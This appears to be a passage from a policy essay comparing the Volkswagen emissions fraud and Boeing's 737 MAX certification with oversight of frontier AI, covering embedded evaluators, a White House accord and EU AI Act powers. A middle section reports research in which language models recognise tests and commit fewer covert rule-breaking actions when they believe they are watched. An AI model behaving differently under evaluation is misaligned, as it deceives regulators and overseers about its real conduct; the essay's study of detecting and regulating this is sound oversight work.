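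The engineering firm IAV helped write the software. Volkswagen owned half of IAV and was its largest customer. IAV's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice states that one of its managers knew the software's purpose by 2008 and told his staff to carry on. IAV agreed to pay a $35 million penalty, according to the department's *United States v. Volkswagen*. Outside contractors may know about a fraud, but they are unlikely to report a client they depend on.

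### The road tests

The EPA had reason to expect cheating, because in 1998 seven truck-engine makers had agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion over software that raised emissions on the highway. But the people who exposed Volkswagen were testing whether diesel cars could meet a strict limit, not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European legislators that they could, according to CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that did the tests. The project cost about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

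Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, including highways, city streets and mountain roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. The third car, from another manufacturer, stayed within the limit except on the mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

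The researchers also had the two Volkswagens tested in CARB's laboratory, where both emitted about half the legal limit or less. They had checked the cars for faults before the road tests and found none. They had also started the road tests with warm engines, which should have made the cars cleaner than in the laboratory. They warned that three cars were too few to support wider conclusions, and they did not accuse anyone of cheating. But the third car had shown that a diesel could meet the limit in most ordinary driving, so Volkswagen still needed to explain its cars' higher emissions on the road.

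### How Volkswagen came to admit it

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, and engineers formed a task force to deal with the regulators' questions. Supervisors decided to hide the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. On 1 October staff told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the difference. The company announced a voluntary recall that December. It also presented a software update from around 2014 as an improvement to the cars, although the update made the software better at recognising a test. CARB asked increasingly detailed questions and ran more tests of its own.

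The regulators then threatened not to certify the diesel cars for the 2016 model year. Volkswagen supervisors asked for a briefing, which took place on 27 July 2015. Hoping to get the new cars certified, they approved a script on 18 August that would continue the deception at a meeting with CARB the next day. At that meeting, one employee ignored his instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently in the laboratory and on the road. On 3 September a supervisor formally admitted to the defeat device but falsely implied that he had only just learned of it.

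The threat made further delay expensive, but it was not enough to make Volkswagen's managers honest, since their first response was to write another script. By then they had known about the possible fines for more than a year, from the task force's presentation in April 2014. A large fine gives a company that is already cheating a reason to keep quiet, since confessing triggers the penalty, whereas a refused certificate, like the cap on Wells Fargo's growth, costs the company money for as long as it stays silent.

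The regulator must also be able to tell whether the answer is true. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve Volkswagen's larger, 3.0-litre diesels until Audi, the subsidiary that made the engines, confirmed that they did not have the same problem as the smaller ones. Audi's staff gave a false assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. CARB could check the company's explanations about the smaller cars against road measurements, but it relied on Audi's assurance about the larger ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had made much the same mistake when it accepted FirstEnergy's account of its inspections.

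After the admission, the agencies changed their tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the agency added screening for defeat devices on 25 September 2015. An official said that carmakers did not need to know what the new tests were. CARB (2015) applied its own screening tests to the 3.0-litre cars, and on 2 November the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating with those cars too. Volkswagen denied it the same day. Less than three weeks later, Audi admitted that at least one undisclosed feature was a defeat device.

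The EPA refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, which stopped their sale in the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2016). That refusal could not clean up the cars people had already bought. In January 2016, CARB rejected Volkswagen's plan to repair those with 2-liter engines (CARB, *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*).

### The cost to the company

The main American settlements came to about $20 billion:

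- Up to $14.7 billion for the 2.0-litre cars. DieselNet's *VW to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle US emission violations* divides this into up to $10.03 billion to buy back nearly 500,000 cars or otherwise compensate their drivers, and $4.7 billion to reduce pollution and invest in cleaner vehicles.
- $1 billion for the 3.0-litre cars.
- A criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.
- Civil penalties of $1.5 billion.

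These figures come to about $34,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars, including about $7,300 in criminal and civil penalties. Even if Volkswagen's managers had put their chance of being caught at only one in ten in 2006, an expected cost of $3,400 a car would probably have exceeded the profit on it. They presumably expected either a smaller bill or a smaller chance of detection. They also knew that the shareholders would pay most of the bill.

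The settlements also required Volkswagen to start testing its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed its fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. This may be the most useful term in the settlements for preventing a repeat, because it makes the company measure what the old certification test missed.

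### The corporate monitor

The plea agreement placed a corporate monitor in Volkswagen for three years. The company proposed candidates and prosecutors chose among them. The monitor could ask for documents, visit sites and interview employees, and had to judge whether senior managers were committed to obeying the law. Volkswagen had to adopt his recommendations or propose another way to achieve the same aim, and prosecutors could treat an unjustified refusal as a breach of the agreement. Volkswagen could not hire him for at least two years after his term ended.

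Under the agreement, the monitor would normally report suspected wrongdoing to the company first, but would preferably go straight to prosecutors if it involved senior management, obstruction of justice or a risk to public health.

The monitor, Larry Thompson, a former US deputy attorney general, also had a limited mandate. He was to rely as far as possible on the company's own account of the original fraud rather than investigate it again. Volkswagen could also withhold material it considered legally privileged, and prosecutors would then decide whether to press for it. In 2018 Thompson complained publicly that the company had withheld or blacked out information on grounds of privilege and privacy. In September 2020 Volkswagen announced that he had certified its compliance programme.

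The certificate meant that the programme was reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect violations, but it could not guarantee that future managers would use the programme honestly. Thompson's detailed reports to prosecutors stayed confidential, so outsiders have little evidence of how much he changed the company. Monitors seem useful for checking that a company carries out specific reforms, but they arrive after the harm and leave on a fixed date. A regulator that expects a firm's leaders to keep resisting also needs permanent inspectors.

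### Who knew

Volkswagen's plea says that supervisors knew about the defeat device, and it defines "supervisors" as senior employees below the Management Board. The most senior of them ran development for the Volkswagen brand and oversaw about 10,000 people. Engineers explained the software to him in July 2012, and he told them to destroy the document they had used. Prosecutors did not need to prove that anyone on the Management Board knew, because American law holds a company responsible for what its employees do in their jobs.

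American prosecutors needed proof against each person they charged, and many of the suspects were out of reach. In January 2017 they announced charges against six executives and employees. The authorities had arrested one of them, Oliver Schmidt, while he was visiting Miami. The other five were believed to be in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. Schmidt later pleaded guilty and received seven years in prison. James Liang, an engineer who had pleaded guilty earlier, received 40 months.

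German courts have moved slowly. In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a Braunschweig court convicted four former managers of fraud. Trend's *Manažéri Volkswagenu sú vinní, súd v kauze Dieselgate rozhodol* reports that a senior manager in diesel development received four and a half years in prison and the former head of drive technology two years and seven months. The other two, including the most senior defendant, a former member of the Volkswagen brand's board, received suspended sentences. All four convictions are under appeal. AWP's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten* reports that the men regard themselves as scapegoats.

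The last large trial opened in Braunschweig on 24 November 2026, more than 11 years after the fraud became public. dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* reports that six former managers and employees are accused of failing to stop the production and sale of cars they knew were illegal. Lawyers for two of them rejected the charges on the first day. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028.

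Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive, resigned within days of the EPA's announcement in 2015. Prosecutors allege that he knew details of the illegal software by May 2014. He denies criminal responsibility, and no court has ruled on the allegation. The Braunschweig court has provisionally discontinued his case because he is too ill to stand trial, and whether the case will ever resume is unclear.

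Rupert Stadler, who ran Audi, is the only chief executive with a final German conviction. He received a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and had to pay €1.1 million. He was convicted of letting Audi keep selling cars after the scandal broke, when he had good reason to suspect they were rigged. That was easier to prove than involvement in the original fraud would have been.

Volkswagen itself made a similar claim against Winterkorn. It concluded that he had failed to investigate promptly after the July 2015 briefing, and in 2021 he agreed to pay the company €11.2 million. Shareholders have since challenged the settlement in court.

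Proving what executives knew was difficult partly because employees destroyed evidence. About 40 people at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents after an in-house lawyer made remarks that several of them took as a hint to do so. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files, but unrecorded conversations can't be recovered. The applications to the EPA also made it easier for leaders to plead ignorance, since a company representative signed them "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief". Under a rule like Britain's Senior Managers Regime, a regulator could punish the responsible executive for failing to check the statement, without proving that a secret conversation took place.

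### Testing the model that people use

An AI developer can change its product much more easily than a carmaker can. The same model may behave differently after a small amount of extra training, or with different instructions or safety filters. A test can therefore cover a different version from the one released, even if nobody intends fraud. In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, differed from the one it had released. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but the ranking's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

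A regulator can deal with much of this by recording a digital fingerprint of the model's files, instructions and filters at the time of the test, and later checking it against what is running on the company's servers. It would have to repeat the check after updates and include versions used only inside the company.

The regulator should also run some tests outside the developer's control, as the West Virginia researchers did on public roads. An agency with the power to test models, such as the EU's AI Office, could open ordinary customer accounts without identifying itself and compare the answers with those it gets in a formal test. It could also examine a sample of real conversations, with users' names removed. These checks would make it much riskier for a company to show the regulator a specially prepared model.

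Random checks work best for faults that happen often. Volkswagen's cars polluted on nearly every trip, so testing two of them was enough to raise suspicion. An AI model might do something dangerous only once in 10,000 uses. An inspector who looked at 1,000 random uses would have less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing it, and would need to look at about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. An AI regulator therefore has to create situations in which dangerous behaviour is more likely, and these are often the situations that look most like a test.

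### Models that recognise a test

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and conversation transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. For a random pair of one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. Models have improved a great deal since then, so humans may no longer do better.

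Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and further experiments showed that models behaved better when they believed they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

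Neither team claims that a company taught its models to recognise tests in order to deceive anyone. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software for that purpose and knew what it did, but a language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. Its developer may not know how much this affects a particular result. A gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use is therefore a reason to investigate the developer, but not proof that the developer lied. The developer would be deceiving the regulator if it knew about the gap and hid it, or created it on purpose, for example to conceal a secret loyalty.

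American emissions law shows how a regulator could act without first settling what an AI developer intended. It defines a defeat device mainly by what a feature does in normal driving, and it requires the carmaker to disclose and justify features that might qualify. A similar AI rule could require developers to measure how much a model's behavior changes when it classifies its situation as a test, report the result, and explain any large difference before release. The regulator could withhold approval until it had a good explanation, and leave whether the developer meant to deceive to a later investigation.

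A strict version of this rule might block nearly every model, since researchers cannot yet reliably remove evaluation awareness or measure all its effects. The regulator could start by allowing a modest gap for harmless behaviour and almost none for dangerous behaviour, such as helping someone make a weapon. It would also need to keep some tests secret, because a developer that trains a model on published tests may teach it to recognise them, even by accident.

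## Boeing's delegated inspectors and the AI companies' outside evaluators

A regulator that wants to design tests a model won't recognise needs people who know the model well, and most of them work for the company that made it. Aviation has had a similar problem for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American airliner, but the law lets it delegate part of that work to private people and companies. At Boeing, the company's own employees do the delegated work.

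In 2026, AI companies began to let outside evaluators in. These evaluators are more independent than Boeing's inspectors, but they have no legal power over the companies.

### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

The FAA used to choose individual engineers at manufacturers to act for it. In 2005 it created a programme that authorises a whole company, which then selects and manages the employees who do the work. These employees check designs and test results against the FAA's rules and can approve many of them on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays these employees and decides whom to promote. The FAA chooses which approvals to keep for itself.

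By 2015 the FAA had 13 open investigations into Boeing, mostly over its failure to correct known faults. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the investigations showed that some employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had been representing Boeing instead. Boeing settled for $12 million, less than a day's gross profit, and would owe up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement in the next five years. It also promised that the two most senior people in the programme would not advocate for Boeing. By mid-2019 Boeing had reportedly missed some of its obligations, but the FAA had not demanded any of the extra money. In 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA collected about $5 million of it.

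### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX updated a 1967 design with larger engines, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots fought for control. All 189 people on board died. A false sensor reading triggered the software again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and another 157 people died.

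An audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. A manufacturer could therefore meet the formal requirements without the regulator fully understanding software that could crash the aircraft.

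Business Jet Traveler summarises several cases from the House investigation in which Boeing's delegated employees had safety information that they did not pass on to the FAA. One of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, but neither the employee nor the company told the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough. In another case, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an MCAS fault in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. The FAA's guidelines assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to report the test, although in December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose much more about such systems.

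In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of the delegated employees who answered perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. These employees can refuse to approve a design, but their managers control their careers.

Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. In one dispute, FAA specialists wanted better protection for the rudder cables in case an engine broke apart in flight. In a survey of the agency's aircraft certification staff, 56 per cent thought outside influence was too strong and was affecting safety.

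The House investigators, who were Democratic staff, blamed regulatory capture. That explanation fits the dispute over the rudder cables, because FAA managers had their experts' evidence and the power to act on it. It fits MCAS less well, because Boeing had kept important facts from the agency. Even an honest and independent FAA might have approved MCAS without those facts.

In 2020, Congress also required the FAA to approve each delegated employee and made it illegal for company supervisors to interfere with their work. The pressure may have continued. In September 2025, the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for several violations. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegated inspector to approve a MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, even though the inspector thought the plane did not meet the rules.

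### The deferred prosecution

In January 2021 Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, under which prosecutors file a charge but put the case on hold, and drop it if the company keeps its promises for a set period. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training airline pilots need. They had concealed that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed, and the group let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each MAX if the airline's pilots needed time in a simulator.

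Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was only $243.6 million, the amount Boeing estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training. As in FirstEnergy's case, a penalty equal to the gain was a weak deterrent.

Prosecutors did not require a corporate monitor, partly because they had concluded that senior managers did not facilitate the fraud. They charged only one individual, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of both crashes, left with about $62 million. He later paid $1 million to settle civil allegations that he had misled investors about MCAS, without admitting them.

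On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. That May, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disagreed, but in July it agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December, partly because it gave the court too little say over the monitor.

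In May 2025, under a new administration, the department decided to drop the case. Boeing agreed to pay or invest $1.1 billion, including another $444.5 million for the families, and to hire a compliance consultant instead of a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November. He wrote that the deal did not secure the accountability needed for passengers' safety, but that the law gave him little room to refuse.

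Boeing therefore avoided a conviction even though it had signed an admission of the facts and prosecutors had found it broke its promises. The Justice Department argued that the outcome of a trial was uncertain and that the deal brought immediate benefits. A conviction might also have endangered Boeing's work for the American military. Prosecutors could be just as reluctant to seek a conviction of a frontier developer that supplies the government. A deferred prosecution puts pressure on a company only while the company believes prosecutors would take it to trial.

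### The limit on production

The FAA responded to the door-panel accident much faster than the prosecutors did. Within three weeks it announced that it would not let Boeing expand MAX production, which capped output at 38 aircraft a month. Federal investigators found that the plane in the accident had left the factory without four bolts that should have held the panel in place, according to Oman Observer's *Boeing can increase 737 Max production*. The FAA could impose the limit without proving that anyone had lied or intended harm.

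The limit worked much like the one on Wells Fargo's growth. Boeing and the FAA agreed on six quality measures, which they review monthly before any increase, according to AirInsight. Boeing presumably supplies much of the data, so the FAA's inspectors have to verify it on the factory floor. They reviewed the production lines before the agency raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The FAA let Boeing move to 47 in May 2026 after another review. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* says Boeing needed the higher output to pay down debt and compete with Airbus.

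It is hard to tell how much of Boeing's improvement came from the limit. In 2024 the company produced far fewer than 38 aircraft a month (Fortune, 2025) because of its own quality problems and a long strike, so the limit cost it little at first. The limit became expensive in 2025, once Boeing could build 38 a month and wanted to build more. If airlines pay about $50 million for a MAX, four more aircraft a month would add $200 million in monthly revenue.

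By October 2026 the limit was again not the main obstacle. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, as saying that reaching a stable 47 a month was taking longer than expected. He also reported a 40 per cent improvement in rework in final assembly since the start of 2025. Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that Boeing has to pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from a new production line.

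The FAA has returned delegated powers to Boeing in similar steps. After the crashes, it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing them in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. The FAA can therefore compare Boeing's decisions with its own and take the power back if they differ.

### Could a regulator do without delegation?

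Defenders of delegation usually argue that regulators will never have enough expert staff. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. A committee that the transportation secretary appointed after the crashes also recommended keeping delegation. The American safety record gives this position some support, because flying became much safer over decades in which the FAA delegated a great deal.

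The FAA was short of staff. Its office supervising Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, while Boeing had roughly 1,500 people doing delegated work. But the size of that office was a political choice. If Elwell's $1.8 billion was an annual figure, it was still small compared with the more than $20 billion that the MAX's grounding cost Boeing alone. Congress could charge manufacturers for inspections, as it charges nuclear operators.

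More FAA staff would not have fixed everything. FAA experts objected to the rudder cables, but the agency's managers overruled them. With MCAS, Boeing's employees had facts that the FAA's engineers would have understood but did not receive. Delegation did the most harm where a company could decide what its regulator learned about a new and dangerous feature.

A reasonable compromise is to delegate routine checks and have the regulator review novel or potentially catastrophic features itself. The regulator should choose the delegates, who should have a legal duty to report serious concerns directly to it. It also needs its own inspectors. Mike Whitaker, who ran the FAA at the time of the door-panel accident, admitted that the agency had relied too much on auditing paperwork and not enough on inspections.

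The staffing problem is worse in AI because few people can evaluate the most capable models and developers pay them far more than a government can. Even so, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, has recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments can probably hire enough experts to check the most dangerous features, but they will need outside help with the rest.

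### The evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators standing access to the company, similar to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These embedded evaluators could watch training, talk to staff and examine how each company builds and uses its models.

The first outside evaluators were in place by mid-October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have office space, computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR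 can object to them publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

This is much better than the position of Boeing's delegated employees, whose concerns often stayed inside the company. But the exceptions could matter. Volkswagen's monitor complained that the company had used legal privilege to withhold information from him. Without customer data, METR may also find it hard to check whether a model behaves the same in real use as in tests.

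Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of the company's risk reports. Evaluators at the middle level will receive more information than those at the lowest and can publish without permission, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR.

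Who pays for an evaluation depends on the evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. But Anthropic will directly pay Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A critical report from Faculty could therefore put much more of Accenture's income at risk than the evaluation fee. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. For the same reason, American law restricts what other services an auditor may sell to a listed company it audits.

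Even METR, which doesn't depend on Anthropic for its fee, depends on it for access. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably choose another evaluator later. Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, whereas large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He is right that six people will miss a lot, but they could still find something important if they can choose where to look, since a few researchers with a small budget exposed Volkswagen.

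OpenAI was further behind. In October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of control:

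- Technical controls: the company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team: staff check that these controls work and fix any faults.
- An outside auditor or evaluator: someone independent of the company makes the same check.
- A board committee: independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company corrects the problems they find.

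Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method and does not provide for a government-appointed auditor. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and will presumably pay it and decide what it sees. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai 2026), Avani Desai, whose firm sells this kind of assurance, asks who audits the AI auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the financial auditors of listed companies, and required a committee of independent directors at each company to hire the auditor and set its pay. The accord provides for a committee of directors but not for anyone to inspect the auditors.

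The committee's power also depends on its position in the company. OpenAI already has a committee that can halt a release. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace directors who disagree with him, so an auditor who discovered that he was deceiving the public would report it to people who need his support to keep their seats.

The accord gives nobody outside the companies the power to stop a model, and it sets no penalty for violations. Trump praised the executives for their "self-policing". If a company falsely claimed to comply, the Federal Trade Commission might sue it for deceiving consumers, but the company could avoid that risk by openly withdrawing. The accord may still be useful where leaders want to comply, because safety staff can cite it when they ask for an audit.

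### Who can say no

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that evaluators who can only look and warn do not control anything. They could not find a laboratory that had described who outside the company can stop it. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, but the paper lists three things that a bank supervisor has and an embedded evaluator lacks: pay that the bank cannot cut off, a known process for escalating concerns, and the power to act at the end of that process.

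One proposal would turn the evaluator into a supervisor by contract. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund managed by an independent body. The supervisor would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could halt training runs above a set amount of computing power, the release of models above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The person with this power would not report to the chief executive, who could not dismiss them.

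Such a contract would have improved Boeing's system considerably, because the proposed supervisor could refuse approval without fearing for their career. It would also depend less on the goodwill of a company's leaders than METR's current arrangement does.

Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a supervision contract binds least when it matters most, because a laboratory facing an expensive halt could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. They write that the contract will hold willing companies but "will not hold the unwilling." They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business, and they accept that lasting oversight will need licensing and sanctions in law. Cloud providers may be poor enforcers, because Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI.

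They also suggest that the power to halt should take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed, so the first to sign does not fall behind its rivals. This is fair to companies that want to cooperate, but a few leaders who refuse to sign could keep the power from ever taking effect.

Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in their proposals. The paper is also a little too dismissive of evaluators who cannot stop anything. METR's reports could matter as much as the road tests of Volkswagen's cars did, if they reached an agency able and willing to act on them. Switzerland's bank supervisor had broad powers and years of concerns about Credit Suisse, as the paper notes, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

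### Employees who speak up

An evaluator with full access to a company's files still needs employees to point out which files matter. Investigators of the 737 MAX relied heavily on employees. The Senate Commerce Committee began its inquiry after whistleblowers contacted its staff in April 2019. The FAA was running simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure to decide whether the aircraft could fly again, and the committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced them. It also found that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes. An employee who had reported these problems only to the FAA might have been reporting them to the officials responsible.

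In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to disparage the company, and could not reveal that the promise existed. If they refused to sign, they risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares had been worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to federal regulators.

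Outside evaluators have raised a similar problem for current staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, employees will be more cautious with evaluators unless the company tells them clearly what they may share.

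Since January 2026, California law has barred frontier AI developers from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The protection covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly pass its reports to their directors and officers, except to anyone a report accuses. That exception is useful when a report accuses the chief executive. The statute does not list private evaluators such as METR among the people protected employees may tell.

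Legal protection can also be slow. In 2017 a former Boeing quality manager, John Barnett, complained to the Labor Department that the company had retaliated against him for raising safety concerns. He was still waiting for a judge to hear his case when he died in 2024. Few employees would risk their careers for a remedy that might take seven years.

Anonymity can prevent retaliation. The EU's AI Office runs a channel for people who work with providers of general-purpose AI models, including contractors. They can send a report through a secure inbox and answer officials' follow-up questions without giving their names, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The office's channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on another firm's model are not anonymous.

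An anonymous report can still reveal who wrote it if only a few people knew the facts in it. European law also protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but an engineer dismissed by OpenAI in San Francisco would probably have to rely on American law.

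## The European AI Act: information requests, model evaluations and fines

The European Commission can test a model itself and then require the developer to withdraw it from the EU, whereas Anthropic's outside evaluators can publish their findings but cannot stop a release. A 2026 survey of twenty jurisdictions found no evaluation body other than the Commission with the power to act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, cannot test a model without the developer's consent.

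The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Every provider must document how it made the model, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy on copyright. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also test them, reduce any risk of large-scale harm, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

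### The powers in order of use

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce these duties, which it does through its AI Office. National regulators can ask it to act. A company that has built a product on someone else's model can do the same under Article 89 if it believes the provider has broken the rules. Employees can use the whistleblower channel.

Article 90 lets the scientific panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission appoints, send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert includes the panel's facts and reasons. The Office may then use any of its powers, but it does not have to.

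The first of those powers is the request for information. *Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documents a provider has to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, set a deadline and warn the provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company is still responsible for answers its lawyers give on its behalf. The Commission can fine a provider for negligent answers as well as dishonest ones, so it does not have to prove that anyone lied.

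The AI Office can evaluate a model if the answers to an information request are not enough to judge compliance. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, it can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the panel. In both cases it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and access to the computers that run it. They can inspect and change the model's internal state while they interact with it. Their access can match or exceed what the company gives its own employees, whereas METR may not see the architecture of Anthropic's models.

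The Commission can also make the company turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. This makes it harder for the developer to prepare a model for the test, although the model might still recognise the test without the developer's help.

If the Commission hires outside experts for an evaluation, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. That would count against Faculty, which Anthropic pays, and might count against METR.

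After an evaluation the Commission can ask for changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what it may request:

- steps to meet the basic duties, such as documentation and copyright;
- measures to reduce a risk, if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

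The Commission can fine a provider that ignores one of these requests. A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and take no further action, much as an American agency would with a consent order. It can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, or if it closed the case based on misleading information.

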